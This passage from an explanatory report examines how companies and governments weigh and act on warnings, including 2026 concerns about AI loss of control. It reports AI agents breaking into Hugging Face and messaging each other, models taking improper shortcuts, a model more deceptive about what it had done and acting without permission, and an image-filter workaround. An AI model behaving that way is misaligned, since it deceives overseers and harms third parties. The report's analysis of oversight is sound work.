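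A law would last longer, but Congress has been slow to pass one. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and members of both parties had called for investigations. Yet the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety, was still being redrafted in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, wanted to add audits for AI that helps build its successors, but her Republican co-author had not agreed. Democrats won both chambers that month and take over in January, so the bill's prospects may improve.

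### Which steps followed warnings and which followed incidents

| Step | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024: OpenAI drops its exit terms | A staff member's refusal, once the press reported it | It acted within a day of Vox's article |
| June 2026: order on early access to models | New models' hacking abilities | A law firm's reading of the order |
| August to October 2026: training pauses | Mainly incidents | OpenAI cited them; Nolan also credits the July letter in part |
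| 12 September 2026: promise of outside evaluators | Both | Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident and self-improving AI, four days after Coxon's post |
| 29 September 2026: the Accord | Incidents for the clause on hacking, public alarm perhaps for the timing | Three signatories had disclosed such incidents |

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the June order as "seemingly in reaction" to cybersecurity risks. There is good evidence that the ideas in Amodei's essay predated Coxon's resignation. Anthropic had called for an option to slow or pause in June, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Coxon probably influenced the timing of the executives' statements more than their views.

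Only one step clearly followed from a staff member's action, a change to employment terms that OpenAI could make with a memo. Executives and officials acted on loss of control mostly after something had gone wrong. The effects of staff action and incidents are hard to separate completely, because incidents also prompt staff to act. Coxon said that the Hugging Face break-in and others like it had raised his concern, and that his decision to leave built up gradually until "it kind of snapped".

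### The case for acting on a forecast

Most people take precautions against disasters they consider unlikely, if the disaster is bad enough and the precaution easy enough. To apply this to AI, suppose for illustration that there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and that an extra year of safety work would remove a tenth of that risk. The extra year would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which in a world of 8 billion people is an expected saving of 8 million lives.

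A one-year delay also postpones whatever good AI would have done. About 60 million people die each year, so on this measure the delay does more harm than good only if a year of advanced AI would prevent more than about 13 per cent of those deaths. With Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent, the delay saves an expected 80 million lives, which is more than the total number of deaths in a year.

The result depends at least as much on how much an extra year would reduce the risk as on how large the risk is. If the year achieves nothing, or lets a more careless developer take the lead, even a high risk of extinction does not justify the delay. Amodei thinks that one or two more years before models reach "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially if companies used the time for alignment. People who accept Hubinger's estimate of the risk can still disagree with Amodei about how much the extra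 time would help.

Extinction cannot be reversed, unlike the false debts that the Australian government could refund after a court case, and proof that would convince everyone might come too late to use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If laws and treaties take years, governments have to start before they are sure. This is a strong argument for what the July letter requested, because the tools for slowing down would cost little to develop even if nobody ever used them.

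### Objections and replies

Experts disagree widely about the risk. The Next Web points out that many serious researchers put it far below Hubinger's figure, some at effectively zero, and that a personal probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control. This disagreement should lower a reasonable outsider's estimate, but not to zero. Someone who thinks Hubinger has a one in ten chance of being right, and that there is otherwise no danger, would still put the risk at 1 per cent.

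People who reject the forecast may also support some of the same precautions. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but he still wants companies to stop developing agents that have hacking tools, few safeguards and no human supervision for days at a time. An advantage of his proposal is that it targets the systems that have actually caused trouble. His claim that companies would lose almost nothing is less convincing, because they are counting on agents that work alone for long periods, and they run some of these agents in tests to find out how dangerous a model is.

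Secrecy makes the warnings hard to check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called them "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models the public can't. Both claims can be true, but accepting the second requires a lot of trust. It would be better to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. If they find that the unreleased models are under control, the public can relax a little. If they don't, the warning no longer rests on anonymous sources. Coxon's argument depends less on secrets than most, since anyone can see that the companies are racing.

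Critics also suspect that the warnings are marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and strict rules may suit large companies that can afford to follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for restraint. Fortune (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner turned his published forecasts into a hedge fund's investment thesis. The theory fits Coxon poorly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns some in OpenAI. It also fits Kokotajlo poorly, because he risked most of his family's money. A profitable warning can still be true, so the motive is a reason to look for other evidence, such as what a company does when restraint would hurt its business. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone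 to slow the AI race*, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

The most difficult objection to slowing down is that a company that does so alone may be overtaken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about the whole country on the day Coxon resigned, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Pachocki adds that defenders will need powerful AI to protect against other people's AI, which he considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He also notes that progress on alignment has often come from work on more capable models. But he warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

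The usual reply is that companies should slow down together. Each may prefer this to a race and still keep racing if it can't tell whether the others have stopped. Outside evaluators could help by letting companies check that their competitors were keeping a promise to slow down. Companies also worry that such an agreement would break competition law, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* says it is unclear whether regulators would allow one. Congress could pass an exemption permitting these agreements, but has not done so.

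An agreement among American companies would still leave out China, where evaluators would need a foreign government's permission. In the thread translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US companies more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

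## How the credibility of a warning is judged

Most internal warnings, unlike forecasts about loss of control, concern something that already exists, such as a faulty product or an unlawful practice, so the person who receives one can look for evidence. But this takes time, and an organisation with hundreds of reports has to decide which to investigate first and what to do about the reported dangers in the meantime.

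### What assessors look at

| Feature of the report | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge | The reporter saw the problem and is not passing on a rumour | Someone can see one part of a system and misunderstand the rest |
| Documents | Emails, logs and test results do not depend on memory | The reporter may have picked out the worst ones |
| Reproducibility | Other people can produce the same fault | Some real faults appear only rarely |
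| Independent agreement | Several people are unlikely to make the same mistake separately | They may all be repeating one source |
| Specificity | Investigators can check names, dates and amounts | An honest observer may have only a vague impression |
| Expertise | An expert can tell a fault from normal behaviour | Experts make mistakes outside their own field |
| Past accuracy | Someone who has been right before is more likely to be right again | A first-time reporter has no record |

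A warning is most credible when others can reproduce the fault, because the reporter's character then hardly matters. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose whenever someone asks in Spanish, anyone can check. Expertise matters more when a fault is hard to pin down. For the April 2025 update, the judgment of OpenAI's testers was more accurate than the test scores. Agreement among reporters adds credibility only if they reached their conclusions independently. Three engineers who each find a fault in separate tests provide much stronger evidence than 30 who have read the same message about it.

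Whether a report is true and how soon the harm would come are separate questions, but OpenAI's rule for calling the police combined them.

### Motive and anonymity

Managers who receive an unwelcome report often ask why the person made it, but the motive is weak evidence of whether the report is true. Beri and Baker found that at least 87 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers they studied acted partly for moral reasons, and that at least a third had a grudge. Their sample covers only successful reports, so it can't show whether a grudge makes a report somewhat less likely to be true, but at least ten people with a grudge had something real to report. The only whistleblower in the sample whose motive may have been purely financial was Harry Markopolos, who correctly reported that Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

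Even people who took part in wrongdoing can provide useful information about it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for information about financial misconduct, and according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it reduced four awards that year, rather than refusing them, because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. A whistleblower's motive still matters because it suggests which parts of the story they might have exaggerated.

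Anonymity may be only a rough guide to a warning's credibility. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, from a company that sells hotline systems, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators confirmed, at least in part, 50 per cent of named reports and 34 per cent of anonymous ones.

Factors other than honesty probably explain some of that gap. Only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, so investigators often could not question them. NAVEX leaves out cases that ended for lack of information, but an investigator with no one to question may also wrongly reject a true report. Anonymity also varies by subject. People withheld their names in 43 per cent of reports about incivility at work but only 7 per cent of reports about an imminent threat, which are much easier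 to confirm. Reports through web forms were more often anonymous than hotline calls, yet investigators confirmed 39 per cent of them, compared with 33 per cent of calls.

An organisation that ignored anonymous reports could miss nearly half of the reports it would otherwise confirm. If it investigated 100 reports, 55 of them anonymous (the median share), and confirmed them at NAVEX's median rates, it would confirm about 19 anonymous reports and 22 named ones.

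### How often reports prove right

The median organisation in NAVEX's data confirmed 44 per cent of the reports on which it reached a verdict. Across all organisations combined, investigators confirmed 83 per cent of reports of an imminent threat, 69 per cent of those about product quality and safety, and 16 per cent of those about retaliation.

These figures reflect organisations' judgements of their own conduct, which matters most for claims of retaliation. Employees may often mistake an ordinary management decision for punishment, or employers may be reluctant to find that their own managers punished someone. The figures are consistent with either or both explanations.

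The SEC's figures look much worse. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists about 24,980 tips and awards to 47 people in the year to September 2024, or one recipient for about every 530 tips. But two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips, and without theirs there was one recipient for about every 230 tips. The same two sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in the following year, when 48 people received awards.

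The other tips were not necessarily false. An award requires a successful enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million, so a true report of a smaller fraud earns no award. The information must also come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, arrive before the authorities ask for it, and contribute to the case. Investigations can take years, so many of the 47 had probably sent their tips well before 2024. In fiscal 2025 one whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and saved staff a lot of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money from the wrongdoers.

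Some true tips may also go unread or be read only briefly. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 employees to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. Nobody knows what share of the unrewarded tips were accurate, and it can't be calculated from the award rate.

### Why most credible reports of grave danger are mistaken

Grave dangers are much rarer than the everyday misconduct usually reported to hotlines, which limits what a good screening process can achieve. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 reports of grave danger, of which 20 are correct. Its screening is fairly accurate, passing 90 per cent of the correct reports and 10 per cent of the mistaken ones.

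| Reports | Real | Mistaken | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Passed by screening | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Rejected | 2 | 882 | 0.2% |

A report that passes screening is about eight times as likely to be real as an unscreened one, but five out of six reports that pass are still mistaken. Mistaken reports outnumbered real ones by 49 to one before screening, so even a small error rate lets many through.

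A stricter screen would pass fewer false alarms but reject more real dangers. If it passed only 1 per cent of mistaken reports and half of the real ones, about half of the reports it passed would be real, but it would reject ten real dangers instead of two.

A second check usually helps. If another team applies an equally accurate test to the 116 reports that passed, about 16 real and 10 mistaken ones will remain, and the share that are real will rise from about 16 to 62 per cent. This works only if the second team's errors are independent of the first's. A team that reads the same file and shares the same assumptions will mostly repeat the first team's errors, and the share will stay close to 16 per cent.

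### When to act

An organisation does not have to believe a report to act on it. It should act when the probability of harm (*p*) multiplied by the loss that acting would avert (*L*) is greater than the cost of acting (*C*), or equivalently when *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

Each of the 116 reports that passed the first screening has a 16 per cent chance of being right. In a hypothetical case, the danger described in one of them would, if real, do $1 million of harm a week for ten weeks. Pausing the product for a week would cost $50,000, and withdrawing it permanently would cost $5 million.

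| Action | Cost | Loss averted if the danger is real | Probability needed | Right at 16%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for a week | $50,000 | $1 million | 5% | Yes |
| Withdraw for good | $5 million | $10 million | 50% | No |

Pausing the product after each of the 116 reports would cost $5.8 million in total and avert $18 million of harm. Withdrawing all 116 products would cost $580 million and avert $180 million. Each pause would have been the right decision, even though 98 of them would turn out to have been unnecessary and a critic could call any one of those an overreaction.

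The probability is often a guess, but a rough estimate can be enough. The pause is right at any probability above 5 per cent, so people who disagree about whether the true figure is 10 or 40 per cent can still agree to pause. If the possible loss is large enough, as with human extinction, the rule can also justify a drastic step at 16 per cent or far less.

A more serious difficulty is that the organisation pays for the pause, while other people suffer most of the harm if it doesn't pause. If the company in this example expected to pay only a tenth of the damage in compensation, a week's pause would save it an expected $16,000 and cost $50,000. The company would keep the product running because that would be cheaper for it. The effect of false alarms on staff is also easy to overlook. After stopping work for nothing 20 times, they may not stop the next time.

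Punishing a company requires stronger evidence than taking a precaution does. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to fines, because companies that expect to be fined whether or not they obey the law have less reason to obey it. This is a good argument against fining a company over a warning that has a 16 per cent chance of being true, but not against asking the company to pause.

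### When to wait

Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and it is justified only if what the organisation may learn is worth more than the harm it should expect in the meantime. If engineers can find out for certain, in a week and at negligible cost, whether the reported danger is real, a week's wait is justified only if that answer is worth more than the harm expected during the week.

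| Plan | Expected cost and harm |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the product now | $5 million |
| Carry on without testing | $1.6 million |
| Test for a week with the product running, then withdraw it if the danger is real | $960,000 |
| Pause the product during the test, then withdraw it if the danger is real | $850,000 |

Waiting for the test is better than withdrawing the product at once, and pausing it while the engineers work is better still. Waiting has an 84 per cent chance of avoiding an unnecessary $5 million withdrawal, which is an expected saving of $4.2 million, compared with $160,000 of expected harm during the week.

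There is no reason to wait for a test that takes longer than five weeks if the product keeps running in the meantime. After five weeks, half of the harm has already happened, and the loss from withdrawing the product would equal the harm that withdrawal could still prevent. The result of a longer test therefore can't change the decision.

Anyone who proposes to wait should be able to say what they expect to find out and by when. The Australian officials who left legal advice on Robodebt in draft for 15 months could not have done so.

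### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Jones made two claims about Microsoft's image generator that should be judged separately. He said he had found a way round the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model the tool ran on. He also said the tool added violent or sexualised content to pictures when nobody had asked for it. The dates up to January come mainly from GeekWire, which obtained his letter to elected officials.

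| Date | Whom Jones told | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | His managers and Microsoft's internal security system | Security staff closed the case that day and suggested OpenAI's website |
| 9 December | OpenAI, through its website | No reply, by his account |
| 14 December | OpenAI's board, in an open letter on LinkedIn | He deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers demanded this |
| 30 January 2024 | Two senators, a congressman and Washington state's attorney general | Both companies said publicly that his technique did not get past their filters |
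| February | Senate staff | A meeting |
| 6 March | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed receiving the letter; Microsoft blocked some prompts within two days |

The first claim may have been wrong. Microsoft said it had investigated Jones's technique, and OpenAI said it had done so as soon as it received his report. Jones replied that, as of that evening, nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns. Both accounts can be true, since a company can test a technique without talking to the person who reported it. But talking to him might have cleared up a misunderstanding or brought out the second claim sooner.

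The second claim was much stronger because Jones had run the tests himself, kept the pictures and named the prompts, so anybody could try them. One prompt, "car accident", sometimes produced a sexualised woman. In a Tom's Hardware opinion piece, *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, Avram Piltch described typing "Jewish boss" several times and getting a series of antisemitic stereotypes.

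Josh McDuffie, a Canadian artist outside the company, had also found that the filters were weak. In October 2023 he got the tool to make realistic pictures of mutilated politicians by asking for red corn syrup instead of blood. He sent the prompt to a new Microsoft scheme that offered up to $15,000 for flaws in its AI, and Microsoft rejected it twice. The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023) recounts that the newspaper's columnist submitted the same prompt, was also rejected, and then telephoned Microsoft's chief communications officer. The company admitted that "there is more we could have done" and blocked the original wording, but a slightly altered prompt still produced pictures of injured people. McDuffie and Jones had separately found that the same product was poorly protected, though not through exactly the same fault, since McDuffie was evading the filters on purpose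 and Jones complained about harmless prompts.

Jones's report had weaknesses too. He did not work on the image generator and tested it in his spare time, so he may not have known what its developers were already planning. If the companies were right to dispute his first claim, a manager could fairly have trusted him a little less on the second. But his record hardly mattered for the second claim once somebody had tested it, which took only minutes of typing in prompts.

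The Microsoft teams behind the two early rejections had asked whether the reports belonged to them, and neither team found that the reporter was wrong. The security staff told Jones that his report did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts. McDuffie's rejection said that his report did not meet the requirements for a security vulnerability. Both teams may have been right that the reports didn't belong to them, but a reporter who gets such an answer can easily think the team has dismissed the danger.

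Jones wanted Microsoft to take the tool off the market until it was safer. He also asked for a "Mature 17+" rating on the Android app. The rating and a block on the worst prompts were clearly justified in December under the rule for acting, since both took little effort and were easy to reverse. Better filters already existed. The Post's columnist found that OpenAI's version of DALL-E 3 refused McDuffie's prompt, and Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems.

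The case for a full withdrawal was weaker, because that would have taken the tool away from everyone who used it harmlessly. Microsoft could have suspended part of the tool instead, as Google did in early 2024 when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after an outcry over historically inaccurate ones.

In three months of waiting, Microsoft seems to have learned little about the second claim that it could not have learned in an afternoon. After Jones's letters became public, the tool began to refuse the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", as well as requests for teenagers with assault rifles, according to The Decoder. It also warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Microsoft said that it adjusts its filters constantly. But these changes matched the pictures Jones had just publicised, and the main difference since December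 was that more people knew about the evidence, so publicity is the most likely cause.

### Outside researchers who reported flaws to OpenAI

Personal contacts can have the same effect as publicity. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, told OpenAI about a serious bug. An attacker who had already compromised someone's device could use it to read all of that person's ChatGPT conversations and invisibly interact with their browser sessions. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the foundation, told Frenkel and colleagues that the report languished in OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he wrote to friends at the company and to Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. They were all responsive, and OpenAI fixed the bug and paid the foundation $500.

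OpenAI's spokesman said the company took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. This is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account, unless the spokesman was counting from when the report reached an engineer. Wardle's experience may not be typical, because researchers whose reports went smoothly have less reason to contact a newspaper.

Giving priority to reports recommended by friends favours researchers who know people at the company over strangers with equally good evidence. Still, a friend's recommendation is some evidence that a report is worth reading, and a team with a long queue has to read some reports first. The bug also required an already compromised device, which may have made it look less urgent.

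People who receive a warning can also take offence at how it was proved. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. They said the flaw could have given them full access to the staff's Slack messages. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate it. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. A company may reasonably object to researchers going further into its systems than they need to, but the demonstration was strong evidence that the flaw was real, whether or not they went too far.

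## Why responses are slow, and what speeds them up

Senior officials in Australia accepted their lawyers' 2014 warning about Robodebt, but the government took five years to act on it. Doubt about whether a warning is true therefore explains only some delays. The nine warnings below faced several other obstacles.

| Warning | Recipient | Response interval | What prompted action | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
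| Sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet, May 2026 | Unknown | About 54 days | An alert on 19 July, after the Hugging Face break-in | Did not reach the leaders who handled incidents |
| Automated alert, 27 June 2026 | OpenAI's on-call staff | 22 days | The alert of 19 July | Meaning not understood |
| Emails about missing monitoring, undated | OpenAI's executives | Months | The break-in | Overruled |
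| Calls to contact the police, June 2025 | OpenAI's managers | No action in eight months | The Tumbler Ridge shooting | Judged below a threshold |
| Testers' unease about a ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Managers of the launch | At least three days | Users' complaints | Judged below a threshold |
| Requests for parental controls, by March 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly | 19 months | Probably the press and officials | Overruled |
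| Report on Microsoft's image generator, December 2023 | Security staff | Three months | Publicity | Did not reach the people in charge of the product |
| Legal advice on Robodebt, November 2014 | Senior officials | Five years | A court challenge | Did not reach Cabinet in plain words |
| Sandra Palmen's memo, March 2017 | Managers of the Dutch benefits office | 2 years 9 months | An advisory committee's report | Overruled |

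Warnings about loss of control are missing because nobody can yet say which actions reduce that danger.

In all nine cases, the organisation acted only after a further event, such as a newspaper article, a court case or a disaster. This pattern is partly due to selection bias, since failures to act on warnings are more likely to become public than successes.

Clearer warnings did not lead to quicker responses. Officials called the Australian legal advice "unequivocal" but took five years to act on it, while OpenAI's testers said only that an update felt slightly off, and the company began to correct it within days of the launch. The difficulty and expense of fixing the fault may matter more. OpenAI could restore an older version of ChatGPT in a day, but the Australian government had already counted on saving nearly A$1 billion. We can't tell from nine hand-picked cases which difference mattered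 most.

### Four obstacles

Each obstacle needs its own remedy. A better reporting channel helps when a warning has not reached anyone with authority, but not when managers have already overruled it, as they did at Meta.

Misunderstanding is harder to fix because the people involved do not know it has happened. On 27 June OpenAI's responders correctly traced the alert to agents passing each other messages, but thought this was part of a hacking test. OpenAI has since written that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's staff also read about a break-in in July without realising that their own agents were responsible. They realised four days later, on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face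 had already done so.

When managers decide that a warning falls below the threshold for action, they have understood it and may agree with it. The remedy is to change the threshold or find a milder action that needs less proof.

The objection at Meta to romantic chatbots that posed as children met none of these obstacles. Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with it, but the chatbots appeared anyway. A warning can also meet several obstacles in turn. Officials kept the Robodebt advice out of the Cabinet papers in 2015, and in 2017 the department abandoned its attempt to find out whether the scheme was lawful.

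### Signals lost in noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor is the classic account of misunderstood warnings. She argued that the Japanese attack surprised the United States because people missed the signals amid the noise, according to *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), an article from RAND, where she worked. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is all the evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere.

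The theory fits the alert of 27 June well, because the signal looked just like the noise during a hacking test, but it does not fit Palmen's memo. The memo's meaning was plain, so better analysis of the evidence would not have changed the managers' decision.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, lists a wider range of causes than she does. As quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), they include dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with, and decisions that drag on because people disagree. Schelling also thought that people can't respond to an emergency until they are sure it is one, by which time it is usually too late. This describes the Tumbler Ridge case better than noise does. OpenAI's reviewers had already picked the account out of millions, and the company then declined to call the police because no attack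 seemed imminent.

A more recent paper, *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treats Pearl Harbor as a problem of timing. An analyst who has seen some signals can warn a decision-maker now or wait to learn more. The right choice depends on how likely each scenario is, how fast the crisis is moving and whether the signals are independent. On this view, an analyst who waits may have noticed the signals but misjudged how much time was left.

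### How deviations become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket and let hot gas escape. The night before the launch, a contractor's engineers had objected to it because they worried about the effect of cold weather on the seals. A presidential commission concluded that NASA's managers had broken safety rules under pressure to keep to the schedule.

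The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster as an example of misconduct. In the thirteenth month, she discovered that the actions she had taken for violations had followed NASA's rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) argues that engineers gradually accepted more and more damage to the shuttle's seals, which had been coming back damaged from missions for years. Each time, they treated the damage as a sign of possible danger, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. A safe flight then seemed to prove them right, and the decision became a precedent for the next one. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. The engineers who opposed Challenger's final launch had written the earlier analyses.

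Cost and schedule still mattered in her account, but as background that managers and engineers took for granted. One manager told her he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the seals, because a booster that sank was expensive to lose. NASA's structure also made it hard to see how serious the problem was. A review began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but was down to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top.

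OpenAI's handling of its agents looks similar to NASA's. Researchers saw models take improper shortcuts so often that patching them became routine. In July 2026 staff repaired a server and restarted the tests, much as NASA made a fix and flew again. But Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents showing how insiders had reasoned, and nobody outside OpenAI has comparable records of its staff's reasoning.

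Robodebt does not fit this pattern. Lawyers objected before the scheme started, when officials had no apparent successes to reassure them. Australia's anti-corruption commission also found that two officials had misled others, which is misconduct rather than a shared mistake.

In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam struck its wing. NASA had come to treat foam strikes as normal too, which appears to fit Vaughan's theory. However, *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the official report that explains the accident this way, so the chapter is not an independent test of the theory.

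### Silence

Some dangers produce no warning because the staff who see them keep quiet. In 2000, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken published a theory of "organizational silence" that tries to explain why whole workforces keep quiet about problems everyone can see. In their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace it to managers who fear criticism from below and who believe that staff are self-interested, that managers know best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers seldom ask for opinions and tend to dismiss bad news or blame the person who brings it. Staff discuss this with each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They can easily exaggerate the danger. If someone who criticised a plan later misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the criticism was the reason.

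Some of this happened with Robodebt, where the brief about the pilot was blocked and some witnesses had feared bringing bad news. At Meta, safety staff objected repeatedly and in writing, so silence was not the problem there.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries, and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought was important. The most common reason was fear that they would be labelled negatively, for example as a "troublemaker", and that this would damage their working relationships. All 40 were part-time business students who had volunteered at one university, so we can't infer much about workers in general from the proportion. The subject they most often avoided was an incompetent colleague or boss, and people may be more willing,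 or more afraid, to speak up when lives are at risk.

Comparisons of response times also miss cases where people stayed silent, because response time is measured from the first warning. An organisation where nobody dares to report anything therefore has no slow responses on record.

### Deadlines and competition

A simpler, economic explanation is that stopping costs more as a launch approaches. The rule for acting on a warning, *p* > *C* ÷ *L*, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a company hears of a fault that, if real, would do $10 million of harm, and could prevent it by delaying its product for a week.

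| When the warning arrives | Cost of a week's delay | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through development | $200,000 | 2% |
| A week before launch, with the advertising paid for | $1 million | 10% |
| A week before launch, with a rival about to release a similar product | $4 million | 40% |

If the warning has a 16 per cent chance of being right, managers should delay in the first two situations. In the third, they would lose money by delaying, even if they had to pay for all the harm themselves. But most of the extra $3 million is business that would go to the rival. Customers who buy an equally good product elsewhere lose very little, so the delay is still worth it for the public. Competition therefore makes companies demand more proof before delaying than the public would want.

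OpenAI's executives gave a release deadline as their reason for going ahead with tests that two employees had called poorly monitored.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest counterexample. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz notes that the decision left Anthropic, a close competitor, in a strong position. But OpenAI had released its previous model less than a month before, so skipping one release hurt it relatively little, and a company with nothing else to sell might have decided differently.

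Deadlines do not explain the Dutch case at all, since the benefits office had no product to launch and no competitor.

### What studies of reporting have found

Beri and Baker's study of 30 whistleblowers is the most detailed evidence on what happens to people who persist with a warning. The researchers drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent 90 minutes to three hours on each. Most of the 30 eventually took their warnings to an outside body. Most also suffered retaliation, including unjust dismissal for 20 to 30 per cent of them. At least 13 per cent received death threats.

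In 19 of the cases, the wrongdoing was continuous and has a known end date. Its median duration was three years, and the mean was about seven because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. These figures count from the start of the wrongdoing rather than from a warning, so they don't measure response time. But at least two-thirds of all 30 whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, which suggests that their hesitation was seldom the main cause of delay. The rest of the time was spent discovering the wrongdoing or getting somebody to act, and the published figures do not separate the two. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, which is the sense of futility that Morrison and Milliken describe.

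The sample is biased towards famous, successful cases, so it is a poor guide to how often internal reporting fails. It probably also makes persistence look more rewarding than it is.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million ordinary internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of a reporting system, which is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six companies do. The higher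 use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements.

The authors think companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits because reports let managers deal with problems early, even though a company with more problems might be expected to have more of both. This is plausible, but the study can't prove it, because well-run companies may both encourage staff to report and break the law less often. The earlier version did find that companies with weaker governance were less likely to use their reporting systems actively. Fines and lawsuits are also only a rough measure of harm. IZA World of Labor, a site that reviews economic research, counts avoiding fines and bad publicity among the benefits of internal reporting, but a company can get those benefits either by fixing a problem or by keeping it quiet.

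Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested company hotlines by making four enquiries to each of nearly 250 companies about possible misconduct, ranging from bribery to harassment (*The Difficulty of Being Good*, 2018). At a fifth of the companies, a disconnected telephone line, bounced email or similar problem hindered enquiries. When an enquiry got through, more than 90 per cent of companies replied promptly. That is better than critics of hotlines would expect, but Soltes could observe only the replies, not whether anyone would have investigated.

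He also cites figures from an association of fraud examiners. Frauds detected through a tip had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by the police. Tips may well have shortened the frauds, but frauds that are easy for colleagues to notice might have ended sooner anyway.

### What shortens the interval

Of the things that speed up responses, outside publicity has the most evidence behind it. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a day of a news article, Microsoft blocked prompts within two days of one, and Meta changed its content rules after a reporter's questions. Publicity can also speed up disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes public pressure on OpenAI three days after it revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. That day a spokesperson said OpenAI would publish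 a technical report, which it did about a month later.

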